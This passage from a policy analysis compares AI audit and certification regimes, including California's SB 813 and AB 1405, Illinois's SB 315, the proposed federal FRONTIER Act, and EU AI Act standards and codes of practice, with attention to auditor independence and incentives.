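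This is close to ordinary negligence law, in which either side can already use a standard as evidence. The clause probably does little more than make it hard to keep an audit out of the trial. It refers only to whether an audit was performed, so a developer whose auditor found serious faults could also cite the audit. The family's lawyers would then want to know what the auditor found and how the developer responded.

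The change weakens a developer's incentive to get certified, but also its incentive to look for a lenient certifier. When a certificate is only evidence, the family's expert can tell the jury that the test was weak, so a developer that expects to end up in court has some reason to choose a demanding certifier.

The law also doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California, and a company isn't liable merely because it failed to meet a standard under the law. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

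### What an IVO has to show

The signed law does not create the standards commission that the California Chamber of Commerce criticised. Under the June version, that commission would have written a minimum standard for AI systems to meet state law and an advanced standard for products that substantially exceed it. The signed law instead gives a smaller job to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

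By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide what applicants have to submit, which auditors qualify as IVOs, and how an IVO can lose its designation. It has to consider existing standards but doesn't have to write any for AI products. Each applicant instead proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods.

Two IVOs could therefore assess the same chatbot in different ways. One might run 6,300 conversations about self-harm, and the other interview the safety team and read its incident log. The agency could reject an applicant whose methods were plainly weak, but the statute sets no required level of safety to judge those methods against. SB 813 comes close to letting IVOs choose their own pass marks, and Lizzeri's model explains why certifiers shouldn't do that.

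The assessed company may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but the company can still hire a more lenient IVO next year, which gives IVOs a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment removed that incentive by assigning auditors at random. An IVO must also be independent of the company in its operations and management, and free from the company's control when it reaches conclusions.

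The agency's procedures for suspending or terminating a designation must consider:

- failures to adhere to appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- poor documentation;
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

Nothing on this list directly concerns how products behave after assessment. If several chatbots passed an IVO's assessment and then endorsed suicide plans, the agency would have to treat this as a sign of incompetence, and the IVO could reply that it had followed its approved method. The agency could reduce this problem by retesting a sample of assessed products, although the law doesn't require it to.

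Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarises its methods and describes changes in its governance or funding. It doesn't have to report how many products it assessed, how many did badly, or what went wrong later. Without that information, outsiders will find it hard to tell a strict IVO from a lenient one.

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors should notice if one of them tries to skew the criteria in its own favour, as McDonnell & Miller did with the boiler code, but they are less likely to object to criteria that are easy for all of them to meet.

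### AB 1405's register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law the same day. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open an online registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must pay a yearly fee, supply information for the agency to publish, and display their registration number in advertisements. After each audit, they must give the client a report with a signed statement that they followed the law.

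Registration makes auditors easier to trace but doesn't certify that they are competent. The digest mentions no examination or minimum experience. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry, or refer the case to the Attorney General. IVO designation is separate and more demanding, because the agency has to consider the applicant's technical expertise.

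The rules on auditors changing jobs became weaker. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final digest bans seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client only during the audit, so an auditor could go easy on a frontier developer and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. The digest also has a general ban on interests and relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence, but an auditor's hope of being hired is hard to prove.

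Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, because the state's Board of Accountancy already regulates them. The board, not the agency, would investigate a complaint against them. This spares accountants duplicate rules, but a board that knows financial audits well may struggle to judge whether an AI audit was competent.

The definition of a covered audit matters more for behavioural safety. SB 813 defines it as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The June version also included audits of whether the AI system itself complied. If a laboratory only tests a chatbot's replies, its work may therefore not count as a covered audit under the final definition. The laboratory could still apply to become an IVO, since the criteria for IVOs concern the risks of an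 AI system or model "in operation".

Neither law creates much demand for audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. She also said that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

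### Where the law requires an audit

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. The law applies to developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and from 2028 an independent third party must audit them every year.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Developers must publish a high-level summary, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency can see the full report. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but the trade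 groups that opposed AB 1405 said there were no comprehensive standards for AI auditing. Unless somebody writes them by 2028, each auditor will have to decide what the phrase means.

An Illinois audit could show that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but not necessarily that the promised test was too easy. If the framework commits the developer to checking whether each model gives help with biological weapons, and the developer does so with 50 simple questions, the auditor can truthfully report compliance.

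California has come close to requiring audits of chatbots. Its 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. An earlier version also required regular independent audits, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. In July 2026 the legislature was considering two more bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, that would require annual independent audits of companion-chatbot operators. The Attorney General would write professional standards for the auditors and could pass information from their reports to public prosecutors.

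These chatbot bills are closer than SB 315 to behavioural certification because the audit would cover duties owed to users. But an auditor would check compliance with the bill's provisions, and might look only at an operator's written suicide protocol unless the Attorney General's standards required tests of the chatbot's replies.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed federal plan for certifiers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would have had the government's AI testing centre license IVOs and required every large frontier developer to hire one. The new bill gives the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and requires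 an IVO only for the very largest developers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year |
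| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter one of the upper tiers. A laboratory that spends $20 billion on a powerful model but has earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO. If it had no product yet and almost no revenue, it would not even need the yearly audit. A company that keeps its best model for internal research could easily be in this position, even though the bill includes internal use in the IVO's review.

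The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Two different reviews

The yearly audit is similar to the one in Illinois. A third party with no financial interest in the developer checks whether the developer followed its own published framework, assesses its internal controls, and signs the report. The auditor does not need a licence. The developer pays, but may not make the payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems the auditor reasonably needs, though it may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

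The IVO considers whether the framework and the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. This is much harder than checking, as an auditor can, that a company delayed a release when its own danger threshold required it to, because the IVO has to judge whether the threshold was set at the right level.

Neither review amounts to certifying behaviour. Suppose a developer promises not to release an agent that succeeds in more than 5 percent of simulated cyberattacks:

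- The auditor checks that the company ran the simulations and obeyed its limit.
- The IVO asks whether 5 percent is too high, and whether the simulations resemble real attacks.
- A behavioural certifier would run the agent itself, under a published standard, and report how often it attacked something without permission.

An IVO could run such tests too, and the bill requires licence applicants to list their proposed benchmarks and methods. But the bill doesn't prescribe any behavioural test, and the IVO's conclusion is about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A developer could satisfy its IVO while its chatbot flattered lonely teenagers, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

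The American measures so far compare as follows:

| Measure | Compulsory? | What the reviewer judges | Who may do it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | No | An AI system's risks, by the IVO's own approved methods | IVO designated by the state | The audit is evidence in a lawsuit |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly for large developers | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework | Independent third party | Published summary, full report open to state officials |
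| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Yes, for large developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Third party with no financial interest | Published report, fines for failing to hold the audit |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Yes, for very large developers | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Licensed IVO | Recommendations, possible referral for an emergency order |

### What "acceptable" means

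Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk that remains, taking into account the probability and size of both. The bill sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

For example, suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $200 billion. One IVO estimates a 1 percent chance that it will cause a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the risk is acceptable. A second IVO puts the chance at 3 percent, which makes the expected loss $300 billion and the risk unacceptable. Nobody can currently estimate such chances to within a factor of three, so both conclusions would be defensible, and the developer would have good reason to hire the first IVO.

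The definition also doesn't seem to require cheap precautions. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the first IVO's estimate to 0.5 percent. It would prevent an expected loss of $50 billion, a thousand times its cost. But the model passes without it, because $200 billion already exceeds $100 billion. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether a careful company would have taken the precaution. Congress could add that test to the definition, or let the Under Secretary set a ceiling for each kind of disaster.

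The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, either. The developer's profits could count alongside cures for disease, and the more valuable a model is, the more danger its developer may impose on everyone else. Regulators of drugs and cars also weigh benefits against risks, but they have records of past injuries, while an IVO would have to weigh a commercial forecast against a disaster that has never happened.

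### What happens after a bad assessment

The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate, and the developer must forward that opinion to the government.

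An adverse opinion doesn't take the model off the market. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or withholding a required report, but no fine for inadequate safeguards alone. The Under Secretary could narrow this gap, because the licensing regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the Secretary makes a new finding. Defying an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

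Safeguards can be "inadequate" even when the risk is far from clearly "imminent". An IVO might conclude that a model had a 2 percent chance of helping someone cause a disaster within three years. The safeguards could well be unacceptable under the benefit test, but lawyers could argue for months about whether the risk was "present or impending", the bill's definition of imminent, while the developer carried on.

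The process would also be slow to start. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of that year. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence in spring 2028, the largest developers would have until spring 2029 to hire one, and the first report might come six months after that. The yearly audits would start sooner, by July 2028.

### When an IVO loses its licence

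SB 813 mostly covers an IVO's methods and conduct, but the FRONTIER Act also covers results. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models it verified failed to reach acceptable risk. The IVO can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure happened because the developer ignored the advice. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading application, loss of independence, and methods that technology has made obsolete.

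Like the payment rule that Bova and his co-authors recommend, this gives the IVO a reason to look hard for problems. It may also encourage the IVO to list every conceivable weakness, so that it can point to a warning whatever happens. A report with 200 recommendations would protect the IVO, but the government would learn little from it about which five were urgent. The Under Secretary could therefore require IVOs to rank their findings and estimate the danger of each.

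The IVO risks little apart from its licence, because the bill protects it from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small evaluators could afford to assess a model that might cause billions of dollars of damage, but solving that problem doesn't require complete immunity for carelessness. A cap on damages, backed by insurance, would limit the IVO's liability while still making it pay for careless assessments.

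Few developers are likely to reach the top tier, so an IVO might have only two clients. By the earlier arithmetic, it would then take a 50 percent chance of losing its licence to keep the IVO strict. The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry and to report their funding sources, but it lets each developer choose its IVO.

The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If a different IVO did the extra assessment, it would be a back-check like the ones in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require a different IVO, and it sets no minimum number of checks, so a busy or reluctant official could order none. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the market for IVOs and on how independent they are.

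### Objections from industry and from supporters of government review

The California Chamber of Commerce had two complaints about SB 813 besides the commission's lack of expertise. It said the bill didn't make clear whether the commission's standards would be advice, unofficial benchmarks or conditions for complying with other laws. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the usual state procedure for regulations, with public comment and court review. This was a fair question, because a nominally voluntary standard can become hard to ignore once juries hear about it.

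TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that California would add to a set of differing state rules. It cited an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that companies could face technically incompatible "best practices". Supporters replied that technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The Alliance for Secure AI therefore wanted a standing commission to keep the standards current, with a higher tier that gave careful developers a credible way to stand out.

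The final law meets many of industry's objections, since it has no commission and no state-written standard for AI systems. It must also align with existing frameworks where practicable and avoid duplicate audits. But the commission was the part of the bill that might have produced a common measurement standard. California now has a way to approve certifiers but relies on others to decide what they should measure. McNerney tells those who would rather wait for national rules that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to act.

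Other critics, including Gottheimer, think outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government review. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by leaving emergency orders to the Secretary of Commerce and giving the Under Secretary access to unredacted reports. IVOs may also subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. But unlike Gottheimer's bill, the Act doesn't require the government to review any model before release.

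Obernolte argues that the bill focuses on the largest developers and gives them clear rules without undermining American innovation, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* from Ripon Advance. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute instead wants audits for every frontier developer. That would close the revenue loophole, but it would also give the few competent auditors more developers to cover.

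### The White House accord

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely concerned with measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing" in the industry.

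The accord and the FRONTIER Act both involve outside auditors, but under the bill the Attorney General could seek fines from a developer that failed to hire one. A company can abandon the accord without breaking the law. It would take a legal risk only if it falsely told customers that an outside auditor had assessed its model. The FTC can act against such claims, as it did against TRUSTe.

The accord might still help create a market for auditors. Six companies have promised outside audits, and they could use a designation from California to choose who performs them. But if they choose before the state publishes its criteria, their auditors' practices could become the "existing standards" that the state must then consider.

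### State law and the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws and bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's 2025 frontier transparency act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the Act targets. Illinois would lose its compulsory audit, but developers there would be subject to a similar federal audit if they were large enough.

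Under the bill, states could still protect children from harm by AI systems, including content that promotes self-harm, and could set conditions for the systems their own governments buy. A yearly behavioural test for children's companion chatbots should therefore remain legal. SB 813 and AB 1405 probably would too, since SB 813 places no duties on developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors. The bill would thus leave states free to experiment with certifying everyday AI behaviour, which Congress has not attempted.

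The House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would override only less stringent state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

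The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Democrats will control both houses of the next one, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

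Without Obernolte, the bill could therefore lose more than one vote. His support made it bipartisan, and its override of state law was a large part of what it offered companies that want a single national rule. AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal restrictions should replace state ones.

A rule that federal law overrides only less stringent state laws would be difficult to apply to certification. Suppose a state requires a yearly behavioural test of every chatbot but no audit of its developer's safety plan, while the federal law would require the audit but not the test. The state law would then be stricter about the product but less strict about the company. Congress would have to specify whether to compare the laws as a whole or one requirement at a time, or leave the courts to decide.

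## European Union law: standards that give a presumption of conformity

Unlike California, which began with the certifiers, the European Union began with requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, sets these requirements and relies on technical standards to explain how to meet them. Companies don't have to follow those standards, but if they do, the authorities presume that they have met the requirements the standards cover.

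### From the Act to the CE mark

The process has five steps:

1. The Act states broad requirements. Articles 9 to 15 deal with risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards. Its request covers ten subjects, according to its own Joint Research Centre.
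3. The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard. National standards organisations then collect comments and vote on the draft in a stage called the enquiry.
4. The Commission checks whether the text reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and if so cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is now "harmonised", and the presumption of conformity begins.
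5. The maker assesses its system or has a certifier do it, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

A standard is only voluntary guidance until the Commission cites it. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* stresses that the presumption is rebuttable even after citation. A regulator starts by assuming that a system that follows the standard complies, but can still show that it falls short. A maker that does not follow the standard has to prove compliance with its own evidence. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that breaking the rules for high-risk systems can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

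The Official Journal cites a particular edition of a standard, so a private committee cannot change the law by publishing a new one. Pennsylvania's rule on injury ratings was struck down because it allowed this.

Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when the standards bodies miss their deadline or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as standards but are harder to depart from, because a maker that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

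### Who does the checking

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition or reading emotions from a voice | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Seven other sensitive uses, such as marking exams, screening job applicants and scoring credit | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
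| AI in products that already need safety assessment, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is a certifier like TÜV Rheinland in the breast-implant case. It can demand more evidence about an AI system and run its own tests if it finds the maker's tests inadequate. In a self-assessment, the maker reviews its own quality system and technical file, and no outsider has to test the product. The product carries the CE mark either way, followed by the notified body's number if one was involved.

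Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps that option only for manufacturers that have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the AI itself. No set of standards or specifications covers all of those requirements yet. The delay therefore leaves makers of these products and of biometric systems without guidance and also prevents them from assessing their own products.

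Notified bodies are scarce too. The Omnibus lets certifiers that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI inside those products for 18 months, if an authority has checked the certifiers' independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

An ordinary companion chatbot isn't in the table because the Act lists high-risk systems by purpose, and companionship isn't a listed purpose. The chatbot's maker has to tell users that they are talking to a machine and must not manipulate them into serious harm, but the Act doesn't require anyone to assess how the chatbot replies to a suicidal user. If the chatbot infers emotions from the user's voice, it becomes a high-risk biometric system and may need assessment by a notified body.

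The Omnibus also gives the Commission the choice of certifier in a small group of cases. If a high-risk system needs outside assessment and its maker also built the underlying model, the maker applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the work at once if the body does it badly. This resembles the Gujarat reform, in which factories lost the right to choose their auditors. But the maker still pays the notified body directly, and the regulation doesn't require random assignment or back-checks. Among the sensitive uses in the table, the rule covers only biometrics.

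### What "appropriate accuracy" means

An AI tutor that marks essays and uses the marks to decide what each pupil studies next is high-risk under the Act. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes the company selling the tutor declare that level in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires the company to test the system against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance, but neither article gives any numbers.

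JTC 21 is supposed to fill the gap. In 2025 it planned a single document on accuracy and robustness. The *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, describes this document as "high-level horizontal requirements" with a method for adapting them to particular uses. Accuracy has since become a separate part, and according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, its scope is still "not specific to any particular sector".

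A single standard that covers every sector can hardly set one pass mark, because an error rate that is tolerable in essay marking might be lethal in a hospital. It would probably set out a procedure instead, in which the maker chooses a metric, sets a threshold, justifies both and records the results.

If each company sets its own threshold, equally good products can get different results. Suppose two companies sell AI tutors that each come within one grade of a teacher's mark on 88 percent of essays. One company has set its threshold at 85 percent and may sell its tutor, while the other has set its threshold at 92 percent and fails its own test. A regulator could reject the lower threshold as badly justified, but the standard would contain no figure to support that decision.

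EU rules can be more precise than this. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes a common specification for medical tests that detect HIV or Covid. It prescribes how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, what to record, and what scores the test must exceed. These are all the parts of an enforceable measurement standard. But tasks that require judgment can be harder to score than a test for HIV, which a blood sample either contains or doesn't. Two teachers, for example, may honestly give the same essay different grades.

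Other committees are writing measurement methods. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists a European draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision and an international one for language systems. These methods could make scores comparable, and a regulator could then add thresholds for particular uses.

### One standard so far

In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies for the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard, EN 18286, and the others were still in development.

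EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, covers the maker's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). In the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, "quality" means complying with everything the Act requires of a provider. Because the standard is about the organisation, following it gives no presumption that the essay tutor marks accurately.

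The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI. According to *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, that standard does not cover reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities, both of which the Act requires.

The other standards are harder to write. Engineers can check conventional software one part at a time, whereas Pouget and Zuhdi compare machine-learning systems to the human body, which doctors can understand only through extensive testing. The Act also covers privacy, discrimination and other rights, for which product engineers have no established measures. Pouget and Zuhdi think the technical difficulty explains why so many AI standards focus on governance and are vague about performance.

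In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. If a draft passes its enquiry, they can now publish it without the usual formal vote, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. They also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. CMS reported that several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

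Draft standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity went out for enquiry in May 2026. EN 18286 took about a year to get from its enquiry to the Official Journal. At the same pace, these three would be cited there around May 2027, seven months before the duties begin for the essay tutor. The accuracy standard is further behind. DIN opened its project on accuracy on 4 August 2026, two days after the Act's original start date for most high-risk systems. If the enquiry began in January 2027 and citation again took about a year, the Commission would cite the standard about a month after makers had to comply.

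### Moving the deadline

Under the Commission's first plan, in November 2025, the duties would have begun after the Commission formally declared that adequate standards or other support were available. The delay after the declaration would have been six months for systems such as the essay tutor and 12 months for AI in regulated products. If no declaration came, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

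Parliament and the member states dropped the trigger and kept the two final dates. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have applied. According to its preamble, the delay was needed because standards and guidance were missing and national authorities were being set up slowly.

The original plan had a sensible aim, since it is unfair to punish a company for missing a target nobody has defined. But companies would not have known when the law would start to apply. The industry would also have had some power to postpone its own regulation, because experts who work for AI companies help to write the standards. Fixed dates remove this reason to delay the standards. They also put pressure on the Commission, which would have to use common specifications or let the duties start without full technical guidance if the standards are late.

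A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch its essay tutor in November 2027 and avoid the requirements until a major redesign. Software changes so often that the exemption may not last long, but that depends on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the underlying model surely should count. Makers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

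### A behavioural ban without a pass mark

The Omnibus also added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the maker lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

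Unlike most of the Act, this rule can be tested directly. A regulator could send an image generator 10,000 requests for a fake nude of a real person, using common tricks to get around its filters, and count how many succeed. The regulation doesn't set a maximum. Under its preamble, safeguards are enough if they match the state of the art and either prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

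If three requests in 10,000 succeeded, the maker would argue that it had reduced the risk enough, and the regulator would argue that anyone could succeed by trying a few thousand times. If the maker is judged against the state of the art, whether it complies also depends on how well its competitors do, just as AILuminate's middle grades depend on its reference models. A published test with a fixed maximum success rate would settle many such disputes, and this narrow ban would be a good place for the Commission to try one.

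A certifier would need legal protection, because producing child abuse material can be a crime even in a test. The preamble says the ban should not prevent legitimate compliance testing where national law provides a defence for such testing.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. All developers of these models must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

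No harmonised standard covers these duties, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, according to the European Parliament. Developers can instead follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025. Most leading developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused. Following the code is a recognised way to show compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and extend it to the whole industry.

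The code lets developers set the most important threshold themselves, much as the accuracy standard probably will. Each signatory defines and justifies the level of risk it considers acceptable, and promises not to release a model that exceeds it. Other parts of the code cover how the company is organised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment to allocate four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

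The code does require outside testing. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to its own staff. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process.
- The developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found no qualified evaluator.

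In the second case, the developer may go ahead if it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This way, releases don't all have to stop because a few evaluators are busy. But the developer has a lot of influence over who counts as qualified, and a short contract with strict confidentiality terms could deter good candidates. The developer also chooses the evaluator, so the code does not address evaluator shopping.

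Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers partly make up for the code's weakness on certifiers, because a developer that hires a lenient evaluator risks having the Commission repeat the test. How much they deter developers depends on how many models the Commission tests.

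The Omnibus lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, also supervise systems built by the developer of the underlying model, with some exceptions. These systems include most of the best-known chatbots. The Office has strong powers: it can inspect premises, order access to a system and appoint outside auditors. But few duties apply to the companion chatbot, since no rule sets an acceptable rate of harmful replies.

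### Two court rulings

Private committees write harmonised standards, but the EU Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law. It first ruled this way in a case about a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings had cracked. The builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed the crushed stone it had bought from Irish Asphalt. The Irish courts asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for the stone, so the Court had to decide whether it could interpret a private document.

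In 2016 the Court of Justice held that it had jurisdiction to interpret a harmonised standard, because the Commission had requested the standard, supervised its development and published its reference, and the standard had legal effects once published. The court also held that the Irish court hearing the case did not have to follow the standard in deciding whether the stone supplied met the terms of the contract.

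For AI, this means that a dispute between a company and a regulator over a clause in the accuracy standard could go to the EU's highest court, and JTC 21 would not have the last word. The presumption also has limits, so a school whose AI essay tutor marks badly could still sue for breach of contract, even if the tutor met every harmonised standard.

Public.Resource.Org, the nonprofit that also fought American standards bodies over access to technical rules, brought the second case with an Irish group, Right to Know. They had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In 2024 the court overturned the refusal because people need to be able to see the rules that determine their rights and duties, but it did not abolish copyright in standards.

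Anyone can therefore ask the Commission for a standard it has cited. The ruling does not cover drafts that do not yet have legal effect. Standards bodies still sell copies of standards, and in July 2026 Luxembourg's Portail Qualité was still directing companies to its online shop.

### Who should decide questions of rights

Critics object to letting engineers on a standards committee decide how much discrimination a hiring system may show, though engineers can reasonably decide technical questions such as how to measure a boiler's pressure. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, and the campaign group European Digital Rights argue that decisions with severe effects on people's rights "need to remain within the remit of the democratic process". A complaint to the European Ombudsman questioned the transparency of the standard-setting process and the range of expertise on JTC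 21.

Supporters can point out that the standards are voluntary, the presumption is rebuttable, and the Commission reviews each text before citing it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone from a member country can comment during the enquiry without belonging to a standards body. ANEC itself helped to write EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

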